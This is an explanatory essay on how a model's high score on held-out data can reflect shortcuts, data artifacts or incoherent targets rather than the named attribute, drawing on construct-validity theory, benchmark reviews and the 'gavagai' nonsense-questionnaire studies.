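# How to tell when a model's high score does not measure the thing it names

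## What a high score shows and what it leaves open

Supervised machine learning trains a program, called a model, to predict labels from examples. Someone collects the examples, such as photographs, X-rays or pieces of text, and records an answer for each, called its label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", "extravert" or "introvert". A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels. The model is usually named after the label, as in "pneumonia detector" or "personality predictor", and a high score on new examples looks like proof that the name is right.

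Sometimes a model scores high because it detects the attribute the label names. But it may instead have learned something else in the examples that happens to predict the label. Or the label's name may cover several unrelated things, so there was no single attribute to detect. The score can be equally high in all three cases.

A label can differ from the thing it stands for, which often nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Extraversion is one, and so is the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer, which developers train reward models to score. Even a medical label may not match the condition it names. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. For two of the three, software produced the label by searching the radiologists'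 written reports for the diagnosis. A model trained on those X-rays learns to predict what the software found in a report, which is presumably close to whether the patient had pneumonia but is not the same thing.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) say in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that a supervised learning model simply predicts the judgement of whoever labelled the data. That seems too strong for labels that record a plain event, such as whether a patient died within a year, but it is about right for most of the labels that cause problems.

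### Held-out tests, accuracy and AUC

A large model can memorise its training examples, so its score on those examples means little. Researchers therefore use held-out testing, in which they set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the model only on these. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarks of this kind as the dominant way of evaluating models. Researchers accept a new method largely because it beats the best earlier score.

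The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model gets right. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once widely used to test new methods, accuracy has reached about 99.87%. But accuracy depends heavily on the mix of examples. Only 1.2% of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues took from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) carried the pneumonia label, so a program that answered "no pneumonia" every time would be 98.8% accurate on them.

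AUC avoids that problem. Most models put out a number, higher when the label is more likely to be positive, and AUC measures how well the number ranks the examples. Draw one positive example and one negative example at random. AUC is the probability that the positive one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. In the notation of Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, where S₁ is the score of the positive example and S₀ that of the negative one,

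AUC = P(S₀ < S₁) + ½ P(S₀ = S₁).

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the name comes from a graph that gives the same number. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives about 0.5. The program that always answers "no pneumonia" gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

A random split draws the training and test examples from one pool. A high held-out score therefore shows that the inputs carry information about the labels, in data gathered the same way, and that the model uses some of it. This rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show what the information is. Andrews and colleagues, who are harsh critics of attempts to read character from faces, concede that the models they criticise reached high accuracy and held up on held-out data, but they dispute the interpretation. They argue that collecting and labelling data always adds some regularity, which a researcher has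 to separate from regularity in the world before explaining either.

### Four explanations of the same score

Suppose a model trained on photographs reaches an AUC of 0.9 on held-out photographs. Any of the following could be why:

- The model reads the construct. What it picks up in the photograph is the attribute that the label names.
- The model reads a correlate of a real construct. The attribute exists, and the model picks up something else that tends to accompany it in the world.
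- The model reads the source or the labelling process. A source is wherever an example came from, such as a website, a hospital, a camera or a group of annotators.
- The target's name covers no single attribute. The label lumps together several different things, and the model has learned to recognise some or all of them.

Real models often rely on both correlates of the label and clues to the source of the data, but the two are worth distinguishing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a model that has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so a watery background predicts the label in any representative sample. Now suppose that every waterbird photograph in the collection also bears a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. The signature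 predicts the label too, but only because of how someone assembled the collection. Unlike the water, it is an artifact, meaning a pattern that collecting or labelling put into the data. A model that relies on the background will still do fairly well on new photographs, though it will fail on a duck in a field, whereas one that relies on the signature will be useless on photographs from anyone else.

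All but the last explanation on the list assume that the name refers to an attribute in the world. The last is that the name may not refer to a single attribute at all. Whether it does is a separate question from whether a model detects the named attribute, and it belongs largely to the theory of construct validity, which psychologists developed to decide when a score measures what it is named for.

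When a model scores well by recognizing where its images came from, the fault is in the data. Pneumonia is a real disease however badly someone gathers the X-rays, so the problem can, in principle, be fixed by gathering them again with the sources balanced. Better collection can't fix a label that covers no single attribute. Suppose a team photographs a thousand people in one studio with one camera, and labels half of them "abnormal" because each is autistic, addicted to a drug or convicted of a crime. A model could well beat chance on these pictures, because long drug use may mark a face and convicted people are mostly men. The source of the images would not have contributed to the score, but the model still would not have detected abnormality, because there is no such attribute to detect.

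A dataset can contain misleading cues and also rest on an incoherent category. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study by Kabir and co-workers that sorted faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal, under the general heading of human abnormality, and reported 89.5% validation accuracy. The images came from the web, and the study did not explain how it assigned them to categories. Andrews and colleagues think the labels very probably came from the search terms. They report that an image search for "autism" returns mostly people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal disorders, and a search for convicted criminals returns mostly mugshots. If they are right, a model could score well by distinguishing mugshots from other photographs and recognising chromosomal disorders, without detecting anything about autism or crime. Other collections of face photographs assembled to detect autism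 raise a similar suspicion. Better photographs would remove the mugshots, but "abnormality" would still be an incoherent category. Dropping that heading and treating the categories as separate targets would not remove the mugshots.

### A worked example with two websites

Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs are labeled positive and 500 negative. Website A supplied 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives, and website B supplied the rest. A model can detect only which website a photograph came from, perhaps through its resolution or cropping. It scores every photograph from A as 1 (positive) and every photograph from B as 0 (negative).

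It is right about 450 positives and 450 negatives, so its accuracy is 90%. For AUC, pair every positive with every negative, which makes 250,000 pairs:

| Positive photo from | Negative photo from | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 202,500 | 1 |
| A | A | 22,500 | ½ |
| B | B | 22,500 | ½ |
| B | A | 2,500 | 0 |

The credits add up to 225,000 out of 250,000, an AUC of 0.9. More generally, if a share p of the positives comes from A and a share q of the negatives comes from B, the website alone gives an AUC of (p + q)/2.

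Within each website, every photograph has the same score, so every pair is a tie and AUC is 0.5. Accuracy is still 90% on each site. For example, the model calls all 500 photographs from A positive and is correct on 450 of them, so a researcher who checked accuracy site by site would see nothing wrong.

A random train-test split cannot reveal the problem either. If 200 photographs go into the test set, about 90 of its 100 or so positives will come from A and about 90 of its negatives from B, because the split keeps the proportions of the pool. Repeating the split, or collecting ten times as many photographs from the same two websites in the same proportions, only makes the misleading score more stable. To find the fault, someone needs a record of where each photograph came from or a test set in which the website doesn't predict the label. With 250 photographs in each of the four combinations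 of website and label, the same model would drop to 50% accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

Zech and colleagues found a milder version of this in real hospital data. Pneumonia labels were common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) and rare at the NIH. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital system reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The formula gives nearly the same figure from the full counts, since Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive X-rays and the NIH about 80% of the negative ones. A neural network trained on images from both reached 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Another network, trained to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, was right on at least 99.95% of the images from each of the two. Patient overlap doesn't explain these results, because no patient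 at these two hospital systems had X-rays in both the training and test sets.

Much of the 0.931 therefore comes from comparing patients across hospitals. The scores within each hospital are still well above 0.5, so the network was detecting something besides the hospital system. That may well have been pneumonia, at least in part. But Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify the department within a hospital, and departments differ in how ill their patients are.

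### Shortcut learning

This kind of failure is usually called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term to group problems that researchers had been studying under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the faces of the people who questioned it. Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

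"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also solve a held-out test from the same pool, so that test can't show which one the network learned. The network learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. The researchers intended it to learn shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer.

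Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology into a rule of caution: researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its score. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle any particular case, because models don't always take an available shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

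Later work has used the word "shortcut" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on shortcuts and "spurious" correlations, a term that in statistics means non-causal ones. Only 4% of the papers relied on causation. The papers most often objected that a correlation failed to generalise to new data (44%). Others objected that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%), or not one a human would use (18%), and many papers gave more than one reason. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also find no agreed formal definition. They offer their own, but it is too broad to diagnose anything, because it implies that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut, provided that some feature tracks the true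 answer perfectly.

Definitions of shortcut learning that depend on a model failing elsewhere can miss cases that matter for measurement. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), for instance, defines it as relying on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. By that definition, a hospital could use a model that relies on a patient's department for years without any shortcut learning, as long as it kept receiving the same kinds of patients through the same departments. The predictions might even be useful, but they would not be based on the patient's lungs. Medical researchers often use "shortcut" for such cases. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists one in which a model identifies a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, and so does best on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

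A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the cue the researchers meant the model to use. Some shortcuts, such as the water behind the duck, are not artifacts, and not every artifact misleads every model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In a standard training set for this task, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. That association doesn't show whether a model relies on the word, so Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspect patterns out of the sentences, kept the meaning intact, and checked whether the predictions changed. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data. BERT relied on several patterns tied to the contradiction label, but RoBERTa did not.

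## What a target needs in order to be measurable

Ravuru and Srivastava could look for shortcuts because people broadly agree on when one sentence contradicts another. There is no such agreement about extraversion or helpfulness. Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests long before machine learning researchers did. They look for construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. They still disagree about whether construct validity also requires the construct to exist.

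### The network around a construct

The simplest way to check a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome the test should predict. An employer who gives applicants a wooden-block puzzle, for example, cares only whether the score predicts good work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases in which no criterion is good enough. Suppose a researcher compares a test of "compulsive rigidity" with psychiatrists' ratings. In the paper's example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Psychiatrists' ratings don't define the trait, so they need checking as much as the test does.

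Their solution was a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects constructs with one another and with things people can observe. The laws may be strict or statistical, but some must involve observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. To validate a test, a researcher assumes that it measures the construct, uses the network to derive predictions, and checks them.

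Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. We can use that correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. But if someone says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined results that, together, anxiety explains and ambition doesn't. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims.

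A higher correlation isn't always better. A questionnaire about attitudes to the church should give different average scores for churchgoers and non-churchgoers, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust one that separated the two groups perfectly, because some people attend without much enthusiasm. A model that predicts a personality label almost perfectly deserves similar distrust, because it may be matching the questionnaire that produced the label, including the questionnaire's quirks.

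If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose which to blame, as long as they collect new data after any change. This gives a determined researcher a lot of room to protect a favourite test, although Cronbach and Meehl also say that nobody can maintain a claim against repeated negative results.

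Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but they showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, they tentatively estimate that creativity accounts for at least 36% of that variance, which puts its share between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is less certain because the test and the laboratory problem could share something other than creativity. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures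 are.

### Crossing traits with methods

The results of two questionnaires can agree because both measure extraversion, or because some people tick "strongly agree" whatever the question. To distinguish these explanations, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the measures with each other. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits.

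They also distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A program that always gives the same photograph the same score is perfectly reliable on a repeat test, even if it detects only which website the photograph came from.

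In this invented example, a questionnaire and ratings by acquaintances each measure extraversion and diligence. The figures in brackets are reliabilities and the rest are correlations.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Extraversion, ratings | Diligence, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (0.8) | | | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.7 | (0.8) | | |
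| Extraversion, ratings | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.5) | |
| Diligence, ratings | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | (0.5) |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether measures of the same trait by different methods agree well enough to be worth pursuing. Here, these measures correlate at only 0.2. That correlation should exceed the correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method, and it does, because the latter is 0.1. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, but it is well below that correlation for both the questionnaire (0.7) and the ratings (0.4). Their last requirement, that the traits show the same pattern of relations whatever the method, can't be checked with only two traits.

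If the 0.7 arose because extraverts really are more diligent, the link between the traits would also show up across methods. Assume that each score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, that a method affects both traits equally, and that the methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. The true correlation between the traits is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Let t and m be the shares of the questionnaire's variance that come from the trait and the method. The reliability gives t + m = 0.8, and the correlation between the two questionnaire scores gives 0.5t + m = 0.7. So t = 0.2 and m = 0.6, which means the method contributes three times as much variance as the trait. The same calculation for the ratings gives 0.2 for the trait and 0.3 for the method.

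Random error also holds the correlations down. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = correlation without error × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the square root of their product is about 0.63, so we would not expect the questionnaire and the ratings to correlate more than that even if they measured the same thing. Dividing their observed correlation of 0.2 by 0.63 raises it to about 0.32. This is still far below the correlation between the two questionnaire scores, which the same correction raises from 0.7 to about 0.88.

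This cap is worth calculating whenever a model predicts a noisy label. A correlation of 0.6 may look mediocre even when it is close to the cap. A correlation well above the cap suggests that the errors aren't independent, perhaps because the model has learned the labellers' habits.

Real tables can look as bad as the invented one. Campbell and Fiske took one from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the ratings (0.82 and 0.80). Their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with the word test's courtesy scores. The word test had a reliability of only 0.28 for courtesy, but that would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.48, so noise doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The children probably formed one good or bad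 opinion of a classmate and applied it to every trait, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske had not looked for bad examples, yet in the typical table they found, the method mattered more than the trait.

The source of a photograph can act like a method in such a table, because it raises or lowers scores regardless of the target. A paper that reports one accuracy figure for one target on one dataset fills in only one entry, and readers can't tell how much of that figure is due to the method without the other entries.

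### Whether the attribute has to exist

Samuel Messick, whose account of validity became very influential among psychologists, treated validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of test scores. A test is therefore never valid in itself, and the same score can support one claim but not another. For instance, the AUC of Zech and colleagues' two-hospital network is much stronger evidence that the network can rank patients from that mixed pool than that it can detect disease in their lungs.

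In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) return to treating validity as a property of the test. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Validation should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

A score can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. A detailed nomological network would rule it out as a measure. Psychology rarely has one, and Cronbach and Meehl concede that a network with many missing strands leaves the meaning of its constructs underdetermined. Several different attributes could then fit the same place in the network.

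*The end of construct validity* raises a sharper objection to treating validity as a property of interpretations. On that view, if someone interpreted the scores of a useless test as measuring nothing, the interpretation would be highly valid. Likewise, seventeenth-century measurements of phlogiston, a substance that burning was thought to release, would have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. A follower of Messick can fairly reply that the interpretation was justified at the time, but the objection is about whether anything was being measured, and there was never any phlogiston to measure.

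The causal account provides no way to find out whether a test is valid. Nobody can inspect extraversion apart from its effects, so evidence that it exists and drives the scores has to come from predictions and comparisons like those of Cronbach and Meehl or Campbell and Fiske. The definition is also easy to satisfy. Reading ability causes some of the variation in scores on a mathematics test full of word problems, so by this definition the test is valid for reading ability. The two-hospital network would be valid for pneumonia if the state of the lungs affected its scores at all. A doctor using the network needs to know how well it measures pneumonia, even if that is a separate question from whether it is valid.

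*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) treats the two accounts as complementary, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* follows it. The causal account states what has to be true, and the other describes how researchers argue for it. That seems mostly right, but the accounts diverge when the attribute may not exist. For such cases, *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) usefully distinguishes construct validity, a feature of a measure relative to a construct, from construct legitimacy, a feature of the construct itself. In these terms, pneumonia is a legitimate construct and "human abnormality" is not. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* similarly argues for separating the validation of tests from the evaluation of theories.

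### Three ways to lack a referent

The referent of a target's name is the real attribute that the name picks out, and some names have no referent. One failed test is not enough to show this, because the test may have been bad. Stronger evidence would be that different measures of the supposed attribute still don't agree after people have improved them, or that some other attribute fully explains their agreement.

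Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from the 1930s on a test of social intelligence. Its three subtests, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states, correlated 0.28 with one another on average. They correlated 0.33 on average with subtests of general mental alertness that used different methods. Because the social subtests were no more closely related to one another than to a test of something else, Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension. Social intelligence may still exist, but these results give no reason to believe that this test measured it. Agreement among the items of a single questionnaire wouldn't be a good reason either, since a questionnaire about a nonsense word, "gavagai", has passed the usual checks.

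A name can also cover several attributes. If so, they should differ in some way, such as by predicting different behaviour or responding differently to an experimental change. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a general attitude to authority in data from 57 people. Attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated 0.64 when both came from interviews, but 0.19 and 0.08 when one came from the interview and the other from a checklist. However, the two measures of attitude to the boss didn't agree with each other (−0.10), so the study can't show that there are two separate attitudes.

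When people use the same word for different things, someone has to choose a meaning before data can show whether a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl describe one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't.

Lastly, the attribute may exist only in raters' judgements. Strangers might largely agree on which faces look trustworthy without knowing who keeps promises. A model could learn to predict their shared judgement, but that judgement would be a fact about the strangers. A researcher could check whether raters from elsewhere give different scores, and whether the ratings predict any conduct that doesn't depend on how others treat the person. If the ratings predict no such conduct, the target would be more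 accurately called "looks trustworthy to these raters" than "trustworthiness". Where raters disagree, as people who compare chatbot answers often do, even their judgement may need to be split into separate targets.

### Vague concepts that became measurable

A vague name can still refer to something real. The concept of temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. Cronbach and Meehl list what recommended a column of mercury as a measure, even though it doesn't resemble hotness. Its expansion roughly tracked what people felt, and different observers read it the same way. Its readings also revealed regularities in nature. Samples of one material melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose nearly in a straight line with the mercury. A theory of moving particles later explained all this, and by then the original criterion, the sense of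 touch, hardly mattered.

Intelligence tests developed partly as the thermometer did. The Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, was first accepted because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for something that was hurting the child's schoolwork or misleading the teachers before they doubted the test. Many people would be less confident in the test now. Intelligence testing still has no theory comparable to the one that explains the thermometer.

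A vague target shows signs of being measurable when better instruments lead to better agreement and reveal regularities that the first crude judgements missed. Agreement among labels of the same kind is not enough, however many labels a team collects.

### From a concept to a benchmark

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed a scheme from political science for measuring abstract concepts. It starts with a background concept, the loose collection of things people mean by a word such as "reasoning". Researchers then choose an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. Finally, they build an instrument, the set of questions, rating instructions and scoring rules that turns the definition into scores. A benchmark can go wrong because the definition leaves out most of what people meant, the questions don't fit the definition, or the scoring is faulty. When a team writes the questions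 without first defining the concept, it is hard to tell which of these happened.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how language-model benchmarks handle these steps. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

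Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated definition that was widely agreed. Benchmarks of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want it to, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite. "Agentic capabilities", for example, included recognising what a user intends and producing output in the right format. A total score for such parts can be useful, but two models may get the same total for different reasons, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately.

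Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence a mere suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted. Just 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But small coding errors would not change the overall pattern.

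In the spirit of Messick, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recommends that researchers state exactly what they want to infer from a score, list the assumptions the inference needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. A claim about image classification in general, for instance, needs assumptions that a score on held-out data can't support.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to infer a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. Psychologists do this for people with latent factor models, which explain correlated scores by a smaller number of hidden variables. Kearns finds that when these models are applied to language models, they tend to produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists have an alternative based on scaling laws, which predict performance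 from size, but it ignores measurement error and overfits the benchmarks.

Kearns combines latent factor models with scaling laws. In the combined model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its scores, with some error. The combined model fitted results from a public leaderboard of language models better than the latent factor models did, and it removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

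This is progress on separating capability from size, but Kearns is too optimistic in suggesting that many flawed benchmarks will give a good estimate by the law of large numbers. Averaging removes independent errors, but benchmarks often share scoring methods and data. In the review, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske's objection therefore applies here too, since a hundred tests that share a method will agree partly because of the method. Better predictions show that the extracted factors capture something stable across benchmarks. To show that one of these factors is reasoning, someone would have to measure reasoning with a different format and different data from the leaderboard's, and check whether the results agree with the factor.

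## A questionnaire about a nonsense word that passed the usual checks

Kearns extracted common factors from benchmarks that were at least designed to test something. In 2017 Andrew Maul, who studies psychological measurement, showed that questions about nothing can also yield a common factor. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes his three studies and adds two more.

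Maul took a standard questionnaire about whether people think intelligence can change and replaced "intelligence" with the meaningless word "gavagai". One item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." He asked 400 people how much they agreed with each item. He asked for their gut reactions, told them there were no right or wrong answers, and told them not to look up unfamiliar words.

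He then analysed the answers as psychologists usually analyse a new questionnaire. They typically estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly the items correlate with one another. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula for alpha doesn't take the items' meaning into account. The eight gavagai items had an alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would have an alpha of 0.90.

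Researchers usually run a factor analysis next, to look for hidden factors like those Kearns extracted from benchmark scores. If there is only one factor, an item's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should have a correlation of 0.72. When the real correlations are close to these predictions, researchers often name the factor after whatever they meant to measure. In Maul's data, two related factors explained 99% of the variance the items shared.

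The gavagai scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original intelligence questionnaire, and 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness. A researcher who believed gavagai was real could have presented the first correlation as convergent evidence and the other two as discriminant evidence.

The rest of each sentence still made sense, though, so people may have been saying whether they think things in general can change. Maul therefore replaced the items with "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use to fill a page. In a third study he removed the text and left only the item numbers for people to respond to. Alpha was 0.96 for both versions. A single factor explained 92% of the shared variance for the Latin and 98% for the blank items, so by these standards the questionnaire was better without any text.

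Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from almost any survey and should not count them as evidence that a questionnaire measures a psychological attribute.

### Whether the questionnaire measured nothing

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, agree with most of Maul's advice but doubt that his results discredit the statistics. Borsboom had earlier helped develop the causal account of validity. They point out that the gavagai items are nearly interchangeable and the blank items are identical. People tend to give similar answers to similar questions, so alpha will be high however people interpret the items.

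They also question whether the gavagai questionnaire measured nothing. Each person may have substituted a trait of their own choosing for the nonsense word and then said whether that trait can change. The scores would then reflect a real difference between people, even if no two of them had the same trait in mind. Finally, they say that these methods assume a researcher has already written the items to measure some attribute, and were never designed to show when that assumption is false.

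This defends the statistics well, but not the way people use them. If alpha and factor analysis assume that there is something to measure, they can't also be evidence for it. Rhemtulla and colleagues make a stronger argument when they dispute that questionnaires give good results by default. They note that researchers often have to reword and discard items to get good results, and they expect that items picked at random from different questionnaires would not produce results like Maul's.

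Questionnaire items with similar wording can produce a factor even if nobody answers them. *semanticfa* (2026) presents software that analyses the meanings of items instead of people's answers, and it describes a clinical scale for which both kinds of analysis gave the same factor structure. Items about one real attribute should also resemble each other, so this match doesn't make the factor spurious. But the same structure would appear even if the attribute did not exist.

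In *Can formal methods provide (necessary and) sufficient conditions for measurement?*, Mari (2017) partly blames the instructions, because asking for gut reactions encouraged people to answer questions they did not understand. Mari wonders what would have happened if they could have chosen "don't know". He works mainly on physical measurement, where the object being measured doesn't have to understand the instrument. A questionnaire works only if people understand it, and Maul's checks tested only whether their answers formed a consistent pattern.

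### What people thought the word meant

Maul's study did not ask participants what they were thinking. Arias et al. repeated the gavagai study with 610 people and then asked whether they had given the word a meaning. The overall results were much like Maul's, with an alpha of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.54 with the intelligence questionnaire. But 81.3% of participants had given the word a meaning, and the results varied greatly depending on which meaning they gave it.

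| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Various other things | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| None | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The 310 people in the third row had many different things in mind, yet their answers had an alpha of 0.94. Alpha was high because each person answered eight similar questions in a similar way, which people can do without agreeing on what the questions are about. Their scores also correlated 0.43 with the intelligence questionnaire, perhaps because people who think one trait can change tend to think the same of others.

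Half of the items say that gavagai can change, and half say that it can't. Among people who reported no meaning, unlike in the other groups, those who agreed with one half also tended to agree with the other. That contradiction explains the low alpha. It also seems to explain why the full sample produced two factors, since each group that gave the word a meaning produced only one.

People's accounts of their own thinking may be unreliable. Participants saw the intelligence questionnaire before they explained what "gavagai" had meant to them, so some may have picked "intelligence" in hindsight. Still, the differences between the groups are too large for the explanations to be entirely made up.

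### How response styles imitate a trait

Private meanings are a less plausible explanation for responses to scrambled Latin, because people would have to invent a new meaning for every item. Arias et al. suspected response styles, which are habits of answering that don't depend on an item's content. For instance, some people give the same answer to every item, and others answer more or less at random.

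In the second study, 548 people rated how accurately seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them, on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). They also rated themselves on seven real adjectives meant to measure extraversion. The made-up words had an alpha of 0.89, against 0.91 for the real ones. The made-up words also fitted a single factor better, scoring 0.99 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The extraversion words scored 0.85, and rose to 0.96 only after the researchers allowed for extra similarity between words such as "bold" and "assertive".

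This can happen even when nobody pays attention to the words. Suppose half of the respondents answer 1 to everything, and the other half choose each answer at random from 1 to 5. Anyone who answers 4 to one item must be in the random half, so their other answers will average 3 instead of 1. The difference between the two groups' averages gives any two items a covariance of 1, and each item has a variance of 2, so every pair of items correlates 0.5. With seven items, alpha is about 0.88. Since every pair has the same correlation, a single factor with loadings of about 0.71 fits perfectly.

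The individual answer sheets can show that there are two kinds of respondent, which the correlations can't. In a factor model, people are spread along a continuous scale and a person's position on it shifts all their answers, so some people should answer mostly 2 and others mostly 3 or 4. In a class model, people fall into separate groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and the groups need not be ordered from low to high. In the invented example, the class model would correctly predict that a large group answers 1 to every question and that everyone else's answers are scattered.

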